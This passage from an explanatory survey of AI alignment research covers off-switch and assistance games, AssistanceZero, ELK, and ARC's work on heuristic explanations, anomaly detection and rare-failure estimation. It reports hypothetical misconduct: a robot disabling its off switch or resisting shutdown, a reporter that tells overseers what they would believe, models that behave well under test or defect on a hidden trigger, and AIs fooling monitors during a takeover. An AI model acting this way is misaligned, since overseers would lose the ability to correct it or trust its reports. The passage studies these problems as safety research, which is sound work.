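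A robot can also become impossible to correct without any programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, and initially gives the shape the person wants a probability of 0.2. When the person puts a block at the side, that probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. A block on top would only strengthen its mistaken belief. If the robot's initial probability for the right shape is below a third, nothing the person does at this point can stop the robot from building the wrong one.

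Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their moves as signals. It interprets the block at the side as a message and builds the right shape. They prove that this gives the best strategy in games where the players can match each goal to a distinct action, but they describe the general problem as intractable.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection, usually called the problem of fully updated deference, came from Yudkowsky's institute. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while it can learn something by deferring. Once it has learned all it can, it has no use for the person's decisions and will act on its best guess. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown even earlier, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

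Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a version of this in the off-switch game, where the person can provide information only by pressing the switch. They warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the example above, deferring to someone who errs 25% of the time is worth 2.5, while disabling the switch and studying the person until the robot knew whether the action was good would be worth 6. The person also gains if the robot does learn the truth. But if the robot's model is wrong, the robot will be just as confident, and the person can no longer stop it.

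The AI also has to be uncertain about the right things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between the institute and Russell's research centre, gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain only about which colour people prefer, so it might ask them about that and still ignore any objection to the paperclips.

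Defenders reply that the objection adds nothing to the first two conditions. If the prior includes the true goals and the model of people is right, a machine that has learned everything it can will know what people want, and they'll have no reason to stop it. This is correct, but many people want machines to defer because they expect designers to get the prior or the model wrong. The machine's uncertainty protects people much less if the designers left the true answer out of the possibilities it considers, which is when an off switch would be most valuable.

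Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't solve the problem, because the machine has no reason to defer to a person if nothing they do could change what it believes. A better reply is that full updating may be a long way off. A machine with a lot left to learn could keep deferring for years, perhaps long enough for people to develop something more reliable. Assistance games are therefore more plausible as a temporary measure than as a permanent solution, and a more capable machine would probably stop deferring sooner.

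### Off-switch games where neither side sees everything

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption but kept a rational person and shared goals. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting the person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

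| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to approve when the computer runs version 2.0 and refuse otherwise, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

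The AI is serving the person's interests here, so this isn't a failure of alignment. But the person can't count on a chance to veto every action, and they may struggle to tell this AI from one that skips the question for worse reasons.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell them everything it has observed. Between these extremes, obvious remedies such as giving the person more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited number of messages can make the AI defer less often. These in-between cases are the important ones because an advanced AI would probably know far more than it could ever explain. The analysis weakens the case for lasting deference, but it doesn't test the other conditions, since it assumes a correct prior, costless human feedback and a single decision.

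### AssistanceZero

Planning in an assistance game is hard because every action changes both the world and what the robot will later know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. This is much easier than the general problem of two players with private information but still very hard, and for years researchers solved only small examples with fewer than 20 possible goals.

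*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a Minecraft-based building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players receive +1 for correctly placing or removing a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

The best assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 7% of the house. Most of the assistant's early attempts were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. To give it a clearer signal, the researchers tried rewarding it only for its own blocks. They note that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. A change that makes training easier can therefore remove the shared reward that the safety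 argument depends on.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It is based on AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search. Besides suggesting moves, its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan. In the same tests as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person to train their assistant with. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning worked best. The table compares assistants working with a simulated person built this way.

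| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated person took |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 245 |
| Trained to predict what people do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The results carried over to real people, who rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar ones. The researchers didn't compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

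AssistanceZero is good evidence that planning is less of an obstacle than it seemed, at least with approximate methods. It also shows that a small amount of data can produce a useful model of people when the task is narrow. The other conditions remain untested. The prior contained the right kind of goal by design, since the person always wanted a house and the blueprint defined success exactly. Good results on new houses don't show what the network would pursue in a very different situation. The game also had no off switch, so the experiment couldn't test whether the assistant would keep deferring if it became confident and wrong.

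### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues applied assistance games to language models without extra training. Their system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

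In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when they reasoned more, so more capable reasoning doesn't automatically make an assistant check what people want.

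REVOIR makes planning manageable by looking only one step ahead, and it can consider any goal that a language model can put into words. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users. In the question-answering test, the same language model proposed what the user might mean, predicted their replies and scored possible answers, so a single wrong assumption about people could affect all three steps.

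## What must hold together for eliciting latent knowledge?

Amplification, debate and assistance games all rely on what people say or do, and people can respond only to what they can observe. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) deals with cases where a model has information that would change people's responses but that they cannot get themselves.

### The reporter and the diamond

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues give the AI that guards the diamond two parts. A predictor uses the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. People can't follow many of the sequences, so they judge only the video, and the search may choose a sequence that fools the camera. Extra cameras would catch some tricks, but a capable enough system might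 fool them all.

The predictor can foresee what a tampered camera will show only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering. This is the latent knowledge. To get at it, developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in that training:

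- A direct translator puts what the predictor's state implies about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video fools the person, which is when people most need the answer. If people mislabel 1% of the training questions, the direct translator scores 99% and the human simulator 100%, so training favours the wrong one.

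### One counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. Under Christiano's worst-case standard, the case only has to be plausible, but the model in it must give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question that it understands, despite having the right answer. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent or that training would find the honest reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new method.

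The cases are deliberately simple. For instance, they assume that the predictor makes its predictions using a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. A method meant to work for any predictor should work for a simple one, even though real networks are messier. The table shows the builder's first four attempts.

| Training method | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on questions people can answer confidently. | The reporter learns to say what an observer would believe. |
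| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. | The reporter learns to check for every trick a person could think of, and misses one that relies on physics nobody knows. |
| Use AI assistants trained by amplification or debate to improve people's understanding. | Teaching people everything the predictor knows costs far more than training the predictor did. |
| Search for the set of beliefs that would let people predict the video best. | The best set has no place for diamonds or robbers, so people can't use it to answer the question. |

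For the third attempt, Christiano and colleagues assumed that amplification and debate worked as well as anyone hoped. The method still failed on competitiveness. In their example, a future model that both predicts how proteins fold and explains why each one folds as it does could take much more compute to train than a model that only predicts. Complete success with amplification would therefore have left ELK unsolved in the worst case.

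In early 2022, ARC invited the public to propose ways of eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to those that survived every counterexample it had already published. It gave smaller awards to 24 others, bringing the total to $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists the main families of proposals and gives a counterexample to each family.

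One prize-winning idea is that developers could penalise reporters whose answers change sharply in response to small changes. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a false picture of the room. If the robber does this faster and faster, the screen eventually goes up between two frames and nobody watching could notice. A human simulator's answer would then jump from "stolen" to "safe", although the event had hardly changed. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

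A counterexample of this kind doesn't show that a method would fail on a real network, and Christiano and colleagues thought some of the simplest methods could be useful in practice. ELK was still unsolved by the worst-case standard in 2022, but nobody had shown that it was unsolvable.

### From answers to explanations

By the end of that year, ARC had shifted its focus to why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how developers would collect cases in which nobody has tampered with anything and explain, in terms of the model's weights, why it predicts a steady image of the diamond. The explanation might be that the model represents light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the AI proposes a new plan, the developers test whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted image. If a robber swaps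 the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because somebody made the fake to match. The usual explanation no longer applies, and people can learn this without spotting the swap.

This approach relies on a chain of claims:

- Surprising behaviour in a network has an explanation.
- Researchers can devise a formal language for such explanations.
- A search can find the explanation at a cost comparable to training the network.
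- Developers can use the explanation to flag outputs produced for abnormal reasons, or to estimate how often rare failures will happen.

Anomaly detection and estimating rare failures can partly substitute for each other, so the chain could still hold if one of them failed, but it has no substitute for the other three links.

### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Suppose 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%. Most mathematicians would assume there was a reason, even if they couldn't prove what it was. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adapts the principle to circuits. In this version, any surprising behaviour of a circuit has a short deductive explanation. A trained network is surprising in the same way, because a network with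 random weights would almost never predict text so well.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits without losing information. The strings have 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and under a random scrambling each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. About a thousand of them should do so, and the chance that none do is about e^(−1024), or one in 10^445.

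Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that checks a circuit using a short hint, which serves as an explanation. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no hint does. This is a much weaker requirement than a proof, because the program may accept a few circuits that lack the property.

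Some coincidences need no explanation beyond chance. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, points out that ten bits are enough to pick out one of about a thousand possible events. If each event has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance.

The best evidence for the principle comes from mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood nearly every surprising regularity. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, found the principle dubious but plausible. He and his colleagues could find a simple reason for almost every famous theorem they examined. But they couldn't find one for the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns the sizes at which a certain kind of grid of +1s and −1s exists and which mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true. If the formal conjecture about circuits turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing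 that networks are explainable and change direction.

### A language for explanations

To show that a network's weights produce a steady image of a diamond, ARC wants something closer to the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof, and it doesn't expect to find a proof. Heuristic arguments often treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) was ARC's first attempt at formal rules for them.

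One of its examples is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If we treat each bit as a fair coin flip, the chance that the output is all zeros is 2^(−256). A new argument could change this estimate, though one that raised it to 2^(−128) would be a major discovery in code-breaking. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a better one.

The explanations might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. A program would use them, so the method wouldn't depend on people understanding everything inside a model. Most interpretability research instead aims at partial explanations that people can follow.

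ARC wants these programs to be mechanistic but has no formal definition of the word. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates roughly what it means with a network that takes 20-bit inputs. A simple argument suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone has tried. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100 divided by 2^20, or about 0.0001, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. This extreme caution is meant to guard against deceptive models, which behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

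Matolcsi thought that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC's attempts hadn't got very far. By the time he left, ARC had set the general project aside to work on the parts that matter most for neural networks.

### Finding the explanation during training

A developer can use an explanation only if it can be found in a reasonable amount of time. *Competing with sampling* therefore includes a "train and explain" version of ARC's conjecture, in which an explaining program runs alongside training and takes an amount of time proportional to it. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles. But "proportional" allows any fixed multiple, and if explaining took nine times as long as training, the result would be the tenfold slowdown that Christiano had called almost totally doomed in 2018.

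In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer explains why a program for analysing a neural network has to follow the network's training. Most cryptographers believe code can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from it except what it does. Nobody could analyse a network whose weights were scrambled this way, but a program that had recorded each piece of structure as training added it wouldn't have to unscramble anything.

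This is a practical problem because AI companies often keep improving a base model they trained earlier. Matolcsi recalled that ARC might have to ask such a company to train a new model from scratch, and that this could be fatal to the plan. Most of the computation also goes into pretraining, when the model just learns to predict text, so the program would need to explain why the model predicts text well in a way that also covers whatever it later does as an agent.

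Christiano wrote in 2022 that finding explanations seemed quite difficult and might not be possible. He wasn't discouraged, partly because in the hard cases he knew of, ordinary training seemed unable to produce an honest reporter even with correct labels. Every approach to eliciting latent knowledge might fail on those cases, not only the one based on finding explanations.

### Flagging abnormal reasons

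Many different reasons lead a real model to predict that the diamond will appear safe, and nobody labels them as good or bad. ARC's 2022 proposal handles this with a cautious rule. Suppose developers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1% of the training cases in which the diamond looks safe. Any set of reasons that explains at least 99.9% of those cases could be the full set of good ones. If any such set fails to explain why the diamond looks safe under a new plan, the developers treat the plan as suspect.

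The rule catches tampering, but it also flags honest behaviour that was rare in training. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the rule would flag a clever defence against a robber just as it flags a hacked camera. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots, which the AI shoots down with its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for an unusual reason, so the rule would raise a false alarm. Matolcsi's colleagues expected only outlandish events to cause false alarms, but he suspected that a slightly different drill would be enough.

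One of ARC's two ideas for telling a novel defence from tampering relies on having two sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. If the AI defends the diamond, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A tamperer has to deal with each sensor separately. Developers could therefore look for a shared cause of the two readings.

The other idea is to delete half of the AI's actions and predict what the cameras would show. Half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it has gone, whereas half of a cover-up may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty stand. Matolcsi thought this was clever but found a case it gets wrong. If the robber is trying to hack the cameras and the AI is protecting them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras hacked, so the cameras show different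 things and an honest AI looks guilty. He knew of no proposed solution.

ARC also hoped that anomaly detection would expose a model that behaves well in training and turns on people later. Matolcsi doubted this because such a model might do both for the same reason, that each was the best way to gain power at the time. Defining the usual reason broadly enough to avoid constant false alarms may also make the betrayal count as normal.

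### Estimating rare failures

The other use for explanations is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model will do something so rare that testers are unlikely to see it. Rare failures matter because they can become common when conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This failure may be almost impossible to find in earlier tests and then happen constantly once 2032 arrives.

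Suppose a detector can recognise a catastrophic output, and developers have enough computing power to test 10,000 inputs. If none of them sets off the detector, the true rate of catastrophe could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. *Competing with sampling* shows how knowledge of the model's structure could help. If the detector fires only when three conditions hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and they are known from the structure to be independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10^18 to measure the combined chance directly. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in testing.

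Early results were discouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabe Wu and Hilton tested small language models with one to four layers. Methods loosely based on ARC's ideas, which extrapolated from the model's internal activations, did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a later ARC estimator that beats ordinary sampling for wide networks with random weights, but a trained network has far more structure to account for.

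A deceptive model could also misbehave only in response to a signal too improbable for estimation to help. *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) repeats Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any set of test inputs that people design in advance will have only an astronomically small probability of including the correct factors, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of misbehavior would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged the problem and hoped that a more sophisticated version of the approach would solve it.

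### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. If someone types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the weights. The weights capture only that one word usually follows the other in the training data. ARC called such a fact an empirical regularity and accepted that the search should leave it unexplained.

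But someone could say the same about "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", and deception could then go undetected. The search therefore needs a way to distinguish facts that can be accepted from facts that must be explained.

ARC responded in 2025 by proposing to give the search a limited budget and a score that rewards it for explaining what matters. Matolcsi didn't see how to define the score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A score that rewards deeper explanations would push the search to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used. The search could use up its budget on such discoveries before it reached the deception.

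Rare failures raise the same difficulty. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is about 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, so it can't be determined by analyzing the weights alone.

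ARC's usual reply was that an explanation needs to contain only as much about the world as the model knows. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't say what this meant. He argued that if it means extracting a probability that the model uses in its planning, that is the ELK problem again.

He also noticed that his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they could deal with empirical regularities, on which they had made little progress. Their experiments used networks trained on exact tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, where everything has an explanation in principle. These tasks are a sensible place to start, but they don't test any of the steps that worried him most. Another ARC researcher replied that empirical regularities would be easier to study once there was a theory of explanations, but agreed that no realistic use of the theory could avoid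 such regularities.

Matolcsi warned that he had never fully understood Christiano's thinking and might be misrepresenting it. ARC supported him in writing the criticism and announced it on its website. Several of his objections concern algorithms that nobody has designed yet, so they show gaps in the plan without showing that those gaps are impossible to fill.

### The plan in 2026

Winer, writing for himself and not for ARC, describes the plan as a pipeline in which developers watch training to detect structure, use that structure to improve a mechanistic estimator, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. He lists five ingredients and is frank about the state of each.

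| Ingredient | State by Winer's account |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Several work well, including one for simple networks with random weights. |
| Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into advice for the estimators | Many of the ideas are half-baked, and ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. |
| A way to handle real-world data | ARC has done little concrete work but now has a list of well-defined technical questions. |
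| Something to align to, meaning a precise function that scores outputs or outcomes | This is the most neglected part, and ARC won't be able to test methods for years. |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold. |

Winer adds that he can't begin to say how anomaly detection would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. Anomaly detection was ARC's main proposal for solving ELK in 2022.

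Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he reduces the plan to two main bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network, and he puts this at less than even odds. His definition of success has three conditions:

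- ARC can find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and keep learning about the environment separate from testing the model's computation.
- The explanations give estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers that sampling can't reach but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving all this before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In the comments on the post, he says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

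### Christiano's reply to Matolcsi

Christiano also answered Matolcsi's criticism in 2026. He agreed that ARC's view had been unclear in 2025, when it expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If the search could accept that, he saw no clear reason it couldn't also accept that the model tells the truth. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. The rules of chess and the weights of the two players determine how much losing a queen hurts a player's chances, so an explanation has to account for it. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words tend to follow "Barack", come from data.

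ARC's search should therefore assume the simplest facts about the data that it can, and derive the model's behaviour from them. It could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact. It wouldn't assume that a particular model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. Winer gives another reason to treat data differently from weights. Training has shaped the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way.

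Christiano also thinks the search no longer has to choose which parts of the model to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, covering all the structure the network had learned. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, which an estimator could work out by running for longer. The search still has to choose which facts about the world to learn. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict how well the model performs, which should include everything the model could have learned itself. ARC has done much less work on this problem.

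He accepts that these changes make the plan look much more ambitious. He thinks they move the difficulty to the earlier steps and make the later ones look more plausible. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

The reply handles the "Obama" example well because it replaces a vague boundary with a rule that researchers can test. But the rule works only if ARC can explain all the structure in a trained model, and it hasn't yet done this even for a tiny one. The later steps look easier if we assume the hardest step succeeds.

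### Has the chain become shorter?

The plan no longer depends on anomaly detection, and the search no longer has to rank the parts of a model by importance. But the problem that anomaly detection was supposed to solve remains. An estimate of how often a detector will fire is only as good as the detector, and a model that can fool cameras may be able to fool a detector too. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this and mostly leaves it for later.

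Christiano raises the case of a takeover that people wouldn't notice even if they investigated. He suggests estimating what a thorough investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems at the most revealing moment, and he thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants. For the rest, ARC would have to define "the diamond is there" as whatever normally causes the observations, and his account of how to do this is "far from a complete story". This is the problem from the 2021 report, and Winer lists it under the search for something to align to, which he calls the most neglected part. The approach therefore still depends on about as many steps as before.

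The first step of the plan has become much easier to test. In 2022, a critic had to argue about what an explanation might be. Now ARC can build an estimator for a particular kind of network and compare it with sampling. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A clear failure to explain small networks on exact tasks would be strong evidence against the whole plan, because every later step needs those explanations. Success would be a major result, but whether the plan can handle real-world data and what to align to would remain almost as uncertain as they are now.

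## Why did several proposals lose credibility together?

Full-solution proposals have lost credibility, though ARC's plan is still active in 2026. Gavin, who surveyed the field in 2023, wrote that its live research agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he joined it. He described the field's unofficial plan as throwing together a dozen methods that work on systems weaker than AGI, and hoping. Even Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, calls ARC's approach a backup plan in case more ordinary methods break down.

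Gavin also complained that researchers have no shared knowledge of which ideas people have abandoned or renamed, and why. A proposal that nobody mentions any more may have failed or been renamed, or the one person working on it may have changed jobs.

### What became of each proposal

Iterated amplification has lost most of the attention it had as a whole plan, though nobody has refuted or finished it. By the end of 2021, Christiano was working on ELK, and Ought was turning to its research assistant. Someone later asked on a forum, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, because AI safety course material from BlueDot Impact seemed to suggest they had. The question received no replies. The idea of using AI to strengthen the overseer has lasted better. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind, and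 researchers there were still training models through debate in 2026.

The people who proposed assistance games are still working on them. Russell, for example, co-authored the 2025 AssistanceZero paper. Carey's 2017 counterexample refuted only one strong claim in the programme, that a machine's uncertainty about what people want is enough to make it accept shutdown.

ELK is unsolved, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now pursuing it by a different method. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimators for simple random networks, and one of its researchers described its progress in 2025 as the fastest since 2022. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly, but it is still small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the 2025 review, estimates that one to ten people work on the approach full time.

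The three proposals failed at different times and for different reasons, but people stopped expecting any of them to become a complete solution soon.

### The same conditions in different plans

Rohin Shah, who summarised Hubinger's comparison for his newsletter, found that seven of the eleven proposals combine a recursive oversight method, such as amplification or debate, with a robustness technique meant to stop the trained model from pursuing an unintended goal. Two more combine a simpler training method with a robustness technique, so nine of the eleven need such a technique.

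For robustness, some proposals use transparency tools, some use regular checks by a competent overseer, and others use relaxed adversarial training, in which an adversary describes the kind of situation where the model would misbehave without having to construct the exact input. Doubt about one technique needn't extend to the others. But Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, report that all eleven proposals rely on interpretability to deal with deception. If this is right, the techniques are less independent than they look.

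The three best-known proposals also have conditions in common:

| Condition | Iterated amplification | Assistance games | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives the intended behaviour in new situations | The distilled model never turns on its overseer | The machine really pursues the person's reward | The reporter stays honest where people can't check |
| People can find out what the model knows | Informed oversight depends on it | Not part of the formal game | This is the problem itself |
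| Human input is a good enough guide | People can split up questions and judge answers | The machine has a correct model of human error | People can label the easy cases |
| The cost is bearable | A stronger overseer reviews only some actions | Planning is tractable | Explanations cost about as much to find as the network |

Only the first row clearly shows the same problem in all three columns. The problems in the last row have little in common beyond the name. AssistanceZero made planning look more manageable, but it did not make explanations easier to find.

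Evidence against a condition that several proposals share should lower confidence in all of them, while the unexplained failure of one proposal should hardly affect the rest. Suppose that three proposals all need one condition with a 0.5 chance of holding, and that each has an independent 0.2 chance of meeting its other conditions. Each proposal then has a 0.1 chance of working. If new evidence cuts the shared condition's chance to 0.25, all three proposals drop to 0.05, although nobody has learned anything about their other parts. If instead one proposal fails and nobody knows why, the shared condition's chance falls only to 0.44, and the other two proposals fall only to about 0.09.

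There is some evidence of the first kind. Christiano wrote in 2026 that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks the last few years have only made this look more likely. If very capable models end up this way however they are trained, many current methods will fail together. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%.

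This is the best reason for losing confidence in several proposals at once, and it also applies to plenty of work that never claimed to be a full solution. But it doesn't affect every plan equally. ARC wants to detect models that behave well only because they are being trained, so the same evidence makes its work more useful, if that work can be done.

### A repair that moved the difficulty

Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that each of Christiano's answers seemed to make another difficulty worse. The argument over ARC's plan shows how this can happen. Matolcsi objected that a network trained on real data contains facts that its weights can't explain, such as why "Obama" follows "Barack".

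Participants in the discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) considered a way around this. Developers could use one network to generate test inputs from random numbers and another to decide which outputs count as catastrophes. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be a purely computational question. But developers would have to train the generator on real data, so explaining its behaviour would involve the same unexplained facts about the outside world.

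Christiano gave a more ambitious answer in 2026, that ARC will explain everything that follows from computation alone. He expects a successful method to predict how much less likely a given chess-playing model is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than someone who plays out a set of games and counts the wins. This removes the vague boundary that Matolcsi had criticised, but the search for explanations then has to achieve much more, and Christiano gives that step less than even odds of success.

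Moving a difficulty from one step of a plan to another can still improve the plan. Suppose the search has a 50% chance of success and the later steps have a 10% chance if it works, so the whole plan has a 5% chance. A change that lowers the search's chance to 30% but raises that of the later steps to 40% would give the plan a 12% chance. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Christiano denies that ARC is running a shell game, and he has a reasonable case, because ARC can test the harder step now. The generator was a worse repair because it left the original objection unanswered. If a plan's defenders keep offering such repairs, people should become less confident in it.

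### Soares on what the plans leave out

Yudkowsky had attacked the parts of one plan. In July 2022, Nate Soares, of the same institute, criticised the field because he thought most of its plans left out a central problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he goes through about a dozen approaches and considers whether each would solve that problem, even if it succeeded on its own terms.

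He calls this problem the "sharp left turn". At some point, an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its alignment doesn't carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people became capable enough, they invented birth control.

Soares makes two objections to ELK. The first is that the new abilities might not come from the training process, just as most human technology accumulated in culture rather than in genes. Developers could then spot bad behaviour but have no quick way to train it out. The second is that the AI might begin to think in concepts that the reporter can't read. Soares imagines scientists who monitor animal brains throughout evolution and become good at decoding vision, then find their tools of little use when one species takes up abstract mathematics. A reporter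 that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would need a way to keep it honest through its own left turn.

He counted nine or more approaches, including ELK and one he attributed to Hubinger, that either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He counted about three others, all supported by his institute, that were attacking part of the problem, but too slowly to improve the odds much. He didn't list amplification or assistance games, but the objection about abilities that don't come from training would apply to both.

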